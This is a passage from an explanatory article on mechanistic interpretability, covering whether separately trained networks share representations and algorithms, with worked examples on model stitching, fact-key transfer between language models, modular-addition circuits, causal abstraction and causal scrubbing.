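Grant suggests a possible explanation. Suppose a network keeps one number for the objects it has seen and another for the responses it has given, and stops when they meet some condition. A third number records their sum but has no effect on the network's behaviour. After five objects and two responses, the three numbers are 5, 2 and 7. The number of responses left is 2 × 5 − 7 = 3, so a linear map can extract it even though the network never uses it in that form. The map can then write 3 into another network's object counter and erase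 everything else. That network gives three more responses, as if the two networks shared a variable for the number remaining.

MAS rules out this solution because information outside the shared subspace stays in place and would interfere. Grant presents this only as a hypothesis about the GRUs. Still, it shows how a one-way map can itself compute a quantity when the sender's states only contain the information needed to compute it.

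MAS can also compare networks trained on different tasks. Grant trained GRUs on chains of additions and subtractions, such as 4 + 3 = 7, + 11 = 18, − 5 = 13, with the number of operations given at the start. These networks must track the current total and the number of remaining operations. MAS could exchange the number of remaining operations with the count in the GRUs that counted objects, but it did worse at exchanging the current total with that count. This was partly because the total could take larger values. When Grant restricted the test to totals in the same range as the number of operations, the gap narrowed but did not close. The GRUs may therefore represent a number differently when they count down than when they do arithmetic.

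In another experiment, Grant treated one of two GRUs as inaccessible, meaning that researchers could record its activity but not insert new states, as with most brains. When Grant tested swaps into this GRU, a rotation trained only to fit one GRU's states to the other's did little better than the worst baseline. The success rate rose substantially when training also used recorded states with the desired properties as targets. For example, the target for a swap meant to produce a count of 2 was a state recorded after the GRU had processed two objects. Fitting one network's states to another's can thus be quite a different problem from finding a usable swap, at least for these networks.

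### Plato's Key

A much larger test on language models gave a more positive result. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model (the receiver) could use another model's (the sender's) representation of a subject to recall a fact. The receiver normally completes the prompt "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". They took the sender's activation at the word "France", mapped it into the receiver's activation space, and replaced the receiver's activation at "Germany" with it. When the transfer worked, the receiver produced "Paris".

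The experiment relies on a common account of how language models recall facts, in which the early and middle layers build a "key" at the last token of the subject and later layers use it to look up the answer stored in the weights. Cheng and colleagues swapped the key and let the receiver's later layers look up the answer.

Their map consists of a rotation and one scale factor. Let z be the sender's key, and let μ_A and μ_B be the average keys of the sender and receiver. The mapped key is

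μ_B + sR(z − μ_A).

R is the rotation that best fits the sender's keys to the receiver's, as in the Procrustes distance. It can also map between models whose activation vectors have different lengths. The factor s scales the mapped keys to about the same spread as the receiver's. Computing either doesn't require gradient descent.

Cheng and colleagues tested 20 pairs drawn from 12 base models, which came from eight families and had between 1.5 and 27 billion parameters. They tested each pair only on facts that both models could recall, from a collection of 8,800 covering 16 relations, such as capitals and authors. They fitted the map on fewer than 5,000 facts, chose the layers that worked best on a second set, and measured the results on a third. No subject appeared in more than one set.

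| State inserted into the receiver | Median share of answers that changed to the intended one | Range across pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver's own state for the other subject | 55% | 44–65% |
| Sender's state, rotated and scaled | 41% | 34–46% |
| Best control, such as a random or shuffled rotation | – | 0.6–2.2% |

The first row is the baseline for the others. Even the receiver's own state at "France" often fails to change its answer, so a perfect map should not be expected to work every time. As a percentage of that baseline, individual pairs ranged from about 60%, for Qwen2.5-14B into Qwen2.5-1.5B, to 93%, for Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-3B. The Llama pair is a special case because Meta made the smaller model by pruning the larger one. In general, a shared family helped little. The median transfer rate itself was 43% for the nine pairs within a family and 40% for the other eleven.

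More flexible maps rarely did better. This table counts the pairs in which each alternative differed significantly from the rotation:

| Alternative map | Better | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Whitened rotation | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| Ridge regression | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Small trained neural network | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Rotation with least-squares scale | 0 | 7 | 13 |
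| Wasserstein Procrustes | 0 | 4 | 16 |

Ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) did much better after rescaling, and the same rotation did worse with a scale chosen by least squares, so the length of the inserted vector evidently matters. Least squares shortens vectors whenever the fit is imperfect. If the rotated keys have a correlation of 0.6 with the true ones and the same spread, the scale with the smallest error is 0.6, which pulls every key towards the average. The scaled keys are closer to the receiver's keys on average but less distinctive, so a map with a smaller fitting error can transfer facts less well.

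Chaining the rotations from model A to model B and then to model C kept a median of 99% of the accuracy of going from A to C directly. This is encouraging because maps fitted to separate pairs need not be consistent. Rotations restricted to 256 principal components per model kept a median of 74%, so a fairly small part of the activation space holds most of what the transfer depends on.

Cheng and colleagues also tested "dark memories", facts that the receiver stores but fails to recall. A rotated state from the sender recovered 18% of them. They conclude that recall can fail because the key is poor, even when the answer is in the weights.

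That conclusion depends on whether the sender's state contains only a key. If its activation at "France" already held some information about Paris, the receiver would not have to look up the whole answer itself. One could check by teaching only the sender an invented fact. If the receiver has to supply the answer, the invented one should not transfer.

Grant's test was harder, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with Grant's finding that a rotation fitted only to activations transferred poorly between GRUs. Cheng and colleagues inserted one state and looked for one short answer. Grant's GRUs had to continue a sequence correctly, step by step, from the inserted state, so a small error had more chances to cause a failure.

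For this one state and this one task, the evidence is much stronger than a similarity score. The receiver's later layers can use the mapped key, and the low scores of the controls show that an arbitrary rotation isn't enough. But a common key doesn't show that the models construct it, or use it to look up the answer, in the same way. The experiment also left the rest of the receiver's activations in place, used the most favourable layers for each pair, and tested only facts that both models knew. To show that whole networks match, similar tests would have to succeed at many layers and on many tasks.

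### Carrying features and steering directions across

If an affine map works for activations, it should also work for the tools that researchers build from them. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tried this with SAEs, probes and steering vectors. A probe is a direction whose dot product with the activation detects a property of the input, and a steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activation to change a model's behaviour.

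Directions that are added to activations convert between models differently from directions used to read them. Suppose that activations h in the first model correspond to Wh + b in the second. Adding a steering vector v to h changes Wh + b by Wv, so the steering vector for the second model is Wv, and the shift b doesn't affect it. An SAE's decoder directions convert in the same way. A probe p has to give the same output on the new activations, so it becomes (W⁻¹)ᵀp, with a correction for b.

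For example, let W double the first coordinate and leave the second unchanged. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1). A probe that adds the two coordinates, also (1, 1), becomes (0.5, 1), because it has to undo the doubling. If W were a rotation, both vectors would change in the same way. If the two models differ in size, W has no ordinary inverse, and transferring a probe requires a separate map from the second model back to the first.

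Similar decoder directions therefore don't guarantee that one network's SAE can read another's activations, as *Features of SAEs are universal* warns.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* found that affine maps could faithfully stitch language models of different sizes within one family. An SAE transferred from one model to another and then trained further converged faster than one trained from scratch. Transferred probes and steering vectors sometimes worked with no further training. In a case study of GPT-2, semantic features, which concern meaning, transferred differently from structural ones. Some features with a specific function kept their roles in the new model.

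The faster training is useful in practice, but it is weaker evidence of a correspondence than the direct transfers, because a starting point can help even if many of its features change later. The maps were fitted only on general internet text, and only between models that share a family and a tokeniser. The division into semantic and structural features was sometimes noisy because it relied on ablations (removing something and observing the effect) that another language model generated.

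### Maps between a sparse and a dense transformer

In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used maps of this kind to explain one network through another. They trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each unit has only a few connections and circuits are easier to trace. To study an ordinary, dense transformer, they trained a sparse one along with maps between the two, called bridges. They placed one bridge before each attention and MLP step, with an encoder from the dense model's activations to the sparse model's and a decoder in the other direction.

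Gao and colleagues trained for a good fit between the two models' activations. During training, they also ran hybrid networks that start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and penalised differences between the hybrids' predictions and the dense model's. They could then change an interpretable activation in the sparse model, carry the change across a bridge, and observe its effect on the dense model. In their examples, the dense model's behaviour changed in the expected direction, but they described these results as preliminary.

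Crossing between two networks at many layers is a stricter test than a single stitch, because the networks have to stay compatible from one step to the next. The sparse network's success shows that a more readable counterpart to a dense model can be built, at least in part. But because the sparse network was trained to be compatible with the dense one, the result doesn't show that two separately trained networks would correspond at every layer.

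## Do networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm?

Exchanging states can show that one network can use what another has computed, but the two may have computed it by different steps. To compare the steps, researchers have to work out each network's algorithm, which is easiest for small networks and simple mathematical tasks. The best-studied task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1.

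### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways small transformers add numbers modulo 59. Both first place the numbers on a circle. On a 12-hour dial, for example, the number t sits at an angle of 30t degrees, so its vector is (cos 30t°, sin 30t°).

The clock method, which Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the two angles, α and β, with the identities

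cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

This means multiplying the entries of one vector by those of the other. The result always has length 1 and points at the sum. The pizza method simply averages the two vectors. All the pairs in this table add up to 6 on the dial:

| Pair | Clock result | Pizza midpoint | Length of midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
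| (1, 5) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| (0, 6) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (9, 9) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | 1 |

The midpoints lie on a single line through the centre, but on both sides of it, like two facing slices of a pizza. The network has to treat both sides alike. It can do so with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The first coordinate of the result is then

½|cos α + cos β| − ½|sin α + sin β|,

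which is −1 for (3, 3) and (9, 9), −0.5 for (1, 5) and 0 for (0, 6). A similar formula gives the second coordinate, which is 0 for all four pairs. Each absolute value needs only two ReLU units, as in network A from the first section.

Each method then scores every possible answer c. The clock's score is cos(30°(a + b − c)), and the pizza's is the same number multiplied by |cos(15°(a − b))|, the midpoint's distance from the center of the circle. For (1, 5), the correct answer, 6, scores higher than 5 and 7 by 0.13 with the clock and by 0.07 with the pizza. For (0, 6), every answer scores zero with the pizza.

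A pizza network therefore needs more circles. It can place the numbers at another frequency, k, so that t sits at 30kt degrees. With k = 2, the numbers 0 and 6 land on the same point and their midpoint has length 1. But the answers 0 and 6 also share a point, so the usual pizza score can't separate them. Zhong and colleagues found that networks form companion circles whose midpoints they can use directly, without doubling the angle. With k = 2, the midpoint of (0, 6) is (1, 0), while that of (3, 9), which sums to 0, is (−1, 0), so the network can give the two pairs different answers.

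Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the circles in one pizza network, it was 32.8% accurate. With three circles it was 91.4% accurate, and adding three companion circles eliminated the errors.

### Which networks learn which?

A standard one-layer transformer learned the clock algorithm, probably because attention can multiply. The network that learned the pizza algorithm had the same design except that its attention was constant. Both networks were perfectly accurate, so Zhong and colleagues devised two measures to tell them apart.

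Gradient symmetricity compares how a small change to the vector for a and a small change to the vector for b affect the score for an answer. A value of 1 means that the two effects always point in the same direction. In the pizza method, only the sum of the two vectors matters, so the effects are the same. In the clock method, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other. The pizza network scored 0.99 and the clock network scored 0.33.

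Distance irrelevance looks at the score of the correct answer. It takes the average spread of this score among pairs with the same difference, a − b, and divides it by the spread over all pairs. In an ideal pizza the score depends only on the difference, so the measure is 0. The pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. (An ideal clock gives every correct answer the same score, which leaves the measure undefined. The trained one was less tidy.)

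Zhong and colleagues then trained transformers that mixed standard and constant attention. As the share of standard attention increased, the learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from the pizza to the clock. In wider networks, the change happened at a higher share of standard attention, perhaps because their linear layers were more capable. Some networks may have used the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

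Many networks seem to have used neither the clock nor the pizza, the two best-understood solutions. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had nearly perfect circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% among those with two to four layers. In others, the numbers formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

### Two explanations of the same networks

Modular addition belongs to a larger family of tasks. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 12 rotations of a dial or the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine two operations from a group and proposed that they do it with matrices:

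1. Turn the operations a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations.
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer c by the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c. The score is highest when c = ab.

For a dial, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2 cos(30°(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case.

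In a network trained on shuffles of five cards, two sets of matrices explained 85% of the variance in the output scores, and deleting the other 15% did not increase the loss. Removing the part of the hidden layer that encoded the product of the larger matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

Chughtai and colleagues found signs of this algorithm in two architectures and seven groups. But a group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, and networks that differed only in their random seeds often learned different ones. The researchers call this weak universality: the networks share a family of methods but not the particular features and circuits.

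Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same design on shuffles of five and six cards and reached a different explanation. In their account, the hidden units add and check for cancellation, with no need to multiply matrices. Suppose a unit tests whether two shuffles together move the card in place 5 to place 1. The contributions to its weighted sum are:

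| Place j | First shuffle moves the card in place 5 to j | Second shuffle moves the card in j to place 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

If the first shuffle moves the card to place 2 and the second moves the card in place 2 to place 1, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0. If the second moves the card in place 4 to place 1 instead, the sum is −4. The sum is zero exactly when the answer is yes. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs another unit with the opposite signs. The two units' outputs add up to the absolute value of the sum, so any activation is evidence against a yes. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of places, identify the shuffle.

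The shuffles that pass one of these tests form a coset, which is the set you get by combining one fixed operation with every member of a smaller group. Stander and colleagues found that almost every unit's inputs were nearly constant on the cosets of some smaller group.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the matrices permute a finite set of vectors that the network has learned, which both explanations had missed. With four cards, for instance, the vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and each shuffle rotates or mirrors the tetrahedron onto itself. The shuffles that send a given corner to a given position form a coset, and a matrix describes how the whole tetrahedron moves, so the two explanations capture different aspects of the same structure.

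Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove lower bounds on accuracy. A program built an idealised network from the explanation, then bounded how far the real network could depart from it. For shuffles of five cards, this method was three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They got no useful bound using only the earlier explanations. The original disagreement was therefore at least partly between incomplete descriptions, although the new explanation does not yet give a strong guarantee for most of the networks.

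### One algorithm at a higher level?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock, the pizza and the solutions found by other kinds of network all carry out one abstract algorithm. They base it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose the answer on a 12-hour dial leaves remainder 0 when divided by 3 and remainder 2 when divided by 4. The first remainder narrows the answer to 0, 3, 6 or 9, and the second narrows it to 2, 6 or 10, so the answer must be 6.

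These lists are cosets, and a unit whose activation follows a wave can pick one out. A wave that repeats every three hours has the same value at 0, 3, 6 and 9. A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful exact cosets, but a wave can still pick out the numbers on which it is high, a set that McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and the combined scores single out the correct one.

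They prove that the number of random frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their bound, ten frequencies have at least a 50% chance of giving the right answer a lead of more than half the maximum score when the modulus is 59. For a modulus a hundred times larger, 21 are enough. In trained networks of several designs, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically. Replacing the activations of individual units with fitted waves left accuracy unchanged in a wide range of networks. In the later layers of transformers, however, the fit required waves in a + b as well as waves in a and b separately.

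McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures. The comparison is fair, but a template this broad leaves many details open, such as how many frequencies a network uses. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use nearly every distinct frequency, about half as many as the modulus. Adding layers or learned embeddings reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. They also suggest that approximate cosets could extend the account to all groups, but they haven't tested the groups between modular addition and the full permutation groups.

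### Where the verdict changes

A follow-up makes a stronger claim about the clock and the pizza. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, looked at all the hidden units that share a frequency. Before ReLU, each unit in the first layer computes approximately

cos(α + φ) + cos(β + ψ),

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts. If the shifts are equal, this becomes

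(cos α + cos β) cos φ − (sin α + sin β) sin φ.

Such a unit depends only on the sum of the two input vectors, as in the pizza method. Across hundreds of trained networks, the shifts were nearly equal with both constant and standard attention. Zhong and colleagues' published clock network also fitted the pattern. In the group of units examined, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the activations formed the same disc as in the pizza network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock, as originally described, does not arise naturally in practice.

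But the two kinds of transformer differ on some measures. The maximum mean discrepancy between them, which is 0 for identical distributions, was only 0.02 to 0.03 for the inputs that most strongly activated the units, but 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the networks as very close on every measure, although they label the 0.78 a very strong difference in their analysis. They show that the ranges overlap on both measures proposed by Zhong and colleagues, so neither measure can classify every network. Some units in networks with standard attention also respond to the sum of the two angles, as they would in a clock.

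Whether the networks share an algorithm therefore depends on what one compares:

| What one compares | Networks with constant and standard attention |
|---|---|
| Overall strategy of combining several frequencies | Same |
| Arrangement of first-layer activations before ReLU | Nearly the same |
| How the scores respond to each input | Often different |
| Which frequencies they use | Can differ even between seeds of one design |

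When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the pizza network failed completely for certain differences between a and b, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Predicting such failures requires the distinction in the third row, but the shared description may be enough to explain why both networks use several frequencies.

A similar problem arises with a third design, in which the network receives the two input vectors side by side instead of added together. Its shifts differ, and its activations form a torus, the surface of a ring, in four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat this as the same kind of solution because a linear map turns the torus into the disc. But that map cannot be reversed. On the 12-hour dial, the pair (0, 6) has torus coordinates (1, 0, −1, 0) and (3, 9) has (0, 1, 0, −1), but both land at the centre of the disc. No map from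 the disc can recover both torus points, so the two representations are not even weakly aligned.

### Different geometry, same dynamics

A recurrent network's algorithm may be easier to see in how its state changes than in where that state lies. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained thousands of recurrent networks of several architectures on simple tasks. One task was to remember whether the most recent pulse on each of three channels was positive or negative.

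A natural solution has a stable fixed point for each of the eight combinations to remember. The network stays at a fixed point until a new pulse arrives. Similarity scores for the networks' activations depended strongly on the architecture, but the arrangement of the fixed points, the transitions between them, and the behaviour of small disturbances near them were often the same across architectures.

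These findings are compatible because a map can preserve dynamics while bending the space. Suppose one network updates its state h to F(h), the other updates its state g to G(g), and a map T relates the two. The dynamics match if

T(F(h)) = G(T(h)),

so that updating and then translating gives the same result as translating and then updating. If h is a fixed point of the first network, T(h) must then be a fixed point of the second. If T is smooth and has a smooth inverse, small disturbances also grow or shrink at the same rates near the matching points. T need not be linear, however, so regression or CCA can give a low score even when the condition holds exactly.

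Matching fixed points is weaker evidence than finding such a map, because the networks could still move between the points along different paths. But it still describes how a memory works in terms that don't depend on the choice of units.

### Comparing both networks with the best predictor

If researchers know the best way to do a task, they can compare each network with that solution instead of directly with the other network. Suppose a dealer repeatedly tosses one of two coins. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%, and after each toss the dealer has a 10% chance of switching coins. An observer who sees only the results starts by giving coin A a probability of 50%. After one head, this rises to 80%, or 74% once the observer allows for a switch. Again allowing for a switch, a second head would raise it to 84%, while a tail would lower it to 43%.

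The dealer is a hidden Markov model, a process that produces visible tokens while moving between hidden states. The observer's probabilities for the hidden states form a belief state, which contains everything the past tokens reveal about future ones. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the possible points may form an intricate pattern. The process that produces the tokens determines this pattern before any network is trained.

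*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that transformers trained to predict the tokens of such processes contain the pattern in their activations, sometimes spread across several layers. It also cites later work that found the same pattern in recurrent networks trained on the same processes. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), a linear map can recover the pattern from the activations of either architecture.

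This is good evidence that the two architectures track the same information, but they may compute it differently. A recurrent network can update its belief after each token, whereas attention has to combine information from many earlier positions. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* interprets attention as moving information within the space of beliefs to build the final pattern.

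It is also necessary to check that the network represents the full belief and not a simpler quantity. In the coin example, the probability of heads is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the probability of coin A, so a network that represented only the probability of heads would seem to represent the full belief. With more hidden states, different beliefs can give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones.

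*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested this in Qwen3.5-9B, an ordinary language model given only sequences from such processes in its prompt. Linear probes recovered the belief states on held-out tokens much better than they recovered random or shuffled ones. For every process except Mess3, the activations also predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities did. A probe fitted to one version of a process worked well on similar versions but poorly on dissimilar ones, so it isn't a universal translation.

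### Circuits in language models

Nobody knows the best algorithm for predicting ordinary text, so researchers compare circuits for narrow tasks. A common test uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". An earlier study of GPT-2 small found attention heads that detect the repeated name, heads that suppress it, and heads that copy the remaining name to the output.

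Merullo and colleagues (2023) found much the same circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium. It shared about 78% of its heads with the circuit for a different task, naming the colour of an object. Both tasks involve picking one item from several, so the overlap suggests that a circuit can be more general than the task researchers used to find it.

Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed several circuits, including the one for names, through the training of Pythia models of different sizes. The circuits emerged after similar amounts of training text. Individual heads sometimes changed roles during training, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same. As with the induction circuits in Pythia and Mamba, different components can carry out the same sequence of steps.

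Trott studied a simpler component, attention heads that attend strongly to the previous token. He used four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each. At 16 points during training, he measured how much each head attended to the previous token, averaged over the positions in a sentence. In every size, these heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. In larger models they emerged slightly earlier, and their attention to the previous token rose faster and reached a higher peak.

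The layer where the heads emerged was less predictable. In the 14-million-parameter model, for example, the strongest heads appeared in the third layer in some seeds and the fourth in others. So of the five kinds of correspondence Trott proposes, the heads match well in timing but less well in position.

Across training, the curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Any two curves that rise from a low level to a plateau at about the same time will be highly correlated, so these figures are weaker evidence of similarity than they look. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so he did not test whether they share a function, which is his minimum requirement for calling two components the same.

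## What would make a correspondence accurate?

Researchers who compare circuits by eye can disagree about whether the steps match, as they did over the clock and pizza algorithms. Causal abstraction provides a test. It represents a network and a proposed algorithm as two sets of variables, each with rules for computing later variables from earlier ones. The two correspond if matching interventions on them have matching effects.

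### A network and an algorithm

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the test with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes a subtotal, x + y, at some known place, and then adds z. To test this, one carries out an interchange intervention on both the algorithm and the network:

1. Run the algorithm on a source input, say (4, 5, 6). The subtotal is 9.
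2. Run it on a base input, say (1, 2, 3), but set the subtotal to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Make the same swap in the network, at the place that supposedly holds the subtotal, and check whether the output is 12.

Suppose that network P has two hidden units holding x + y and z, while network Q has two holding x and y + z. Both networks add their units, so both always output the correct sum. To test whether the first unit holds the subtotal x + y, we can copy its value from a run with x = 4 and y = 5 into a run with y = 2 and z = 3. If the unit holds the subtotal, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. P passes because it outputs 12. Q fails because its first unit becomes 4 while its second stays at 5, so it outputs 9.

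Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. P's IIA is 100%, while Q's is 10% on random digits because its output is right only when the base and source inputs have the same y. Ordinary accuracy is the case where the base and source are the same input, so it doesn't distinguish P from Q.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, state the general condition roughly as follows:

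τ(state of the network after intervention i) = state of the algorithm after intervention ω(i).

The map τ translates the network's states into states of the algorithm, and ω does the same for interventions. Intervening on the network and then applying τ must give the same state as translating the intervention with ω and carrying it out on the algorithm. A probe that finds the subtotal in the activations doesn't test this, because the network might never use what the probe finds.

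Geiger, Lu and colleagues tested whether the internals of two networks matched an algorithm for judging the logical relation between two sentences containing words like "every", "no" and "not". The algorithm compares matching phrases and combines the results up a tree. A BERT model that was 88% accurate on the task partly matched the algorithm, while an LSTM that was 46% accurate showed none of its structure.

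Even if both networks had matched the algorithm perfectly, that would have shown only that they are similar in the ways the algorithm describes. The simplest algorithm, for example, has one input variable and one output variable, so it is an abstraction of any two networks with equal outputs, however different their internals.

### Two networks

A stricter comparison matches the first network to the second instead of to an algorithm. If the map τ is also invertible, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call it a bijective translation and regard the two models as equivalent descriptions of the same causal process. Model Alignment Search tests a similar condition on part of each network's state.

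Networks A and C from the first section show what the condition involves. The affine map between them sends A's hidden activations (a₁, a₂) to (a₁, a₁ − a₂ + 10). This table follows three runs on the input −3:

| Change to A | A's activations | A's output | Matching activations in C | C's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 3) | 3 | (0, 7) | 3 |
| Set the second unit to 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 10) | 0 |
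| Set the first unit to 5 | (5, 3) | 8 | (5, 12) | 8 |

In the first section, setting the second unit of each network to zero gave outputs of 0 and 10. This looks like a causal mismatch only if we assume that the units match one to one. The intervention in C that matches "set a₂ to 0" is "set c₂ to c₁ + 10", which depends on C's other unit. Ordinary interventions fix a variable at a constant, so they can't express this. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore extend the theory to interventions that build a new rule from the old ones.

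The map preserves the effect of every possible change to the hidden layer. For any a₁ and a₂, C's output layer computes 2a₁ − (a₁ − a₂ + 10) + 10 = a₁ + a₂, which is A's output. The match fails only in how the networks compute their hidden activations from x. When x is below −10, C doesn't produce the mapped activations itself, as the stitched network showed.

Swaps also reveal the failure, but only in one direction. Suppose the hypothesis is that both networks add the positive and negative parts of x. Take the inputs −20, −3 and 4, and swap the negative part for every ordered pair, including each input with itself:

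| Negative part taken from | Inserted into | Swaps that give the predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 9 of 9 |
| A | C | 9 of 9 |
| C | A | 6 of 9 |
| C | C | 6 of 9 |

C does not preserve the negative part below −10, so every swap that takes the negative part from C's run on −20 fails. A test that only carried states from A into C would not detect these failures.

The score also depends on the choice of inputs. Swaps from C into A have an IIA of 100% if the inputs are spread evenly between −10 and 10, but 75% if they are spread evenly between −20 and 20. A graded score also requires a measure of error and a way to combine the errors. For inputs between −20 and 20, the average error is 1.25 and the largest is 10. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues leave these choices open because the right ones depend on the purpose. For example, the largest error matters more than the average if rare failures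 are dangerous.

### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions test whether a relevant change has the predicted effect. A complementary test is whether supposedly irrelevant changes leave the behaviour alone. Chan and colleagues introduced a method for this in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). They used it on explanations of how a small language model continues repeated patterns and how another network judges whether parentheses balance. It works as follows:

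1. State which part of the network stands for which variable of the algorithm, and which connections matter.
2. Choose a base input and start from the network's output.
3. Where the hypothesis says that a connection doesn't matter, replace the activation it carries with the one from a random input.
4. Where a connection does matter, replace the activation with one from a random input that gives the algorithm's variable the same value as the base input does.
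5. Treat the parts that supply these activations in the same way, and continue back to the input.
6. Repeat for many base inputs and measure how much of the original performance survives.

Suppose the base input to the adding networks is (1, 2, 3), which has a subtotal of 3. The input (3, 0, 8) has the same subtotal, so replacing the first unit's activation with its activation on that input should not change the output. P still outputs 6, but Q outputs 3 + 5 = 8, so the hypothesis is wrong for Q.

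The method could also test a claimed match between two networks by taking the replacement activations from the other network. Suppose network R stores 2(x + y) and z. On (3, 0, 8), R's first unit holds 6. The map from R to P halves this to 3, and inserting the 3 into P's run on (1, 2, 3) should leave the output at 6. Doing this for every matched part at once, with a new random input for each, would test the whole correspondence. The commenter who suggested a "mechanistic correspondence" may have meant something like this, but Redwood Research's two test cases each involve a single network.

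Researchers often measure performance as the share of the loss recovered. If the loss is 2.0 normally, 5.0 with everything randomised and 2.6 after scrubbing, the hypothesis recovers 80%. Averaging the loss can hide errors, since some predictions may improve while others get worse. For two networks, it would be safer to compare outputs on each input.

A vague hypothesis also passes easily. If the hypothesis is that every detail of the input matters, the only permitted replacement is the original activation, so performance can't fall. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out, causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to choose inputs and never intervenes on it. It therefore doesn't show that changing a variable in the algorithm corresponds to changing anything in the network.

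### A reason instead of a sample

All of these tests sample inputs and interventions, so they can miss rare failures. Suppose two networks disagree only when two particular units are both highly active, and each unit is highly active on one input in a thousand. If these events are independent, the networks disagree on one input in a million, and a test on 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of finding a disagreement.

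The estimate of one in a million comes from a simple heuristic argument. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study such arguments, which treat two quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. They are deductive in style but open to revision. If the same feature turned out to activate both units, for example, the estimate would rise towards one in a thousand. Christiano and colleagues list properties that a formal method for making such estimates should have, but they know of no method that has them all. Their main open problem was whether any method could accept the good arguments and reject the spurious ones.

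A proof leaves no such uncertainty, but one that checks every input explains nothing and quickly becomes too long. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to shorten proofs by using an understanding of the network. They proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list, using 102 proof strategies and networks from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure, which add up as the proof moves through the network. The proofs by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues for group operations use the same idea.

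One proof strategy can work for networks trained from many seeds. A strategy relies on the network's mechanism, so if it gives a tight bound for two networks, both probably have the structure it relies on. Each proof is still about only one network, though. If two proofs each guarantee 95% accuracy, the networks must agree on at least 90% of inputs, but they may reach their answers in different ways.

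A proof about a pair of networks would have to use the map between them. The first section's two-step explanation of why A and C agree is such a proof, and it covers infinitely many inputs. No one seems to have published a heuristic argument or a compact proof of this kind for two separately trained networks.

### What if the map does the work?

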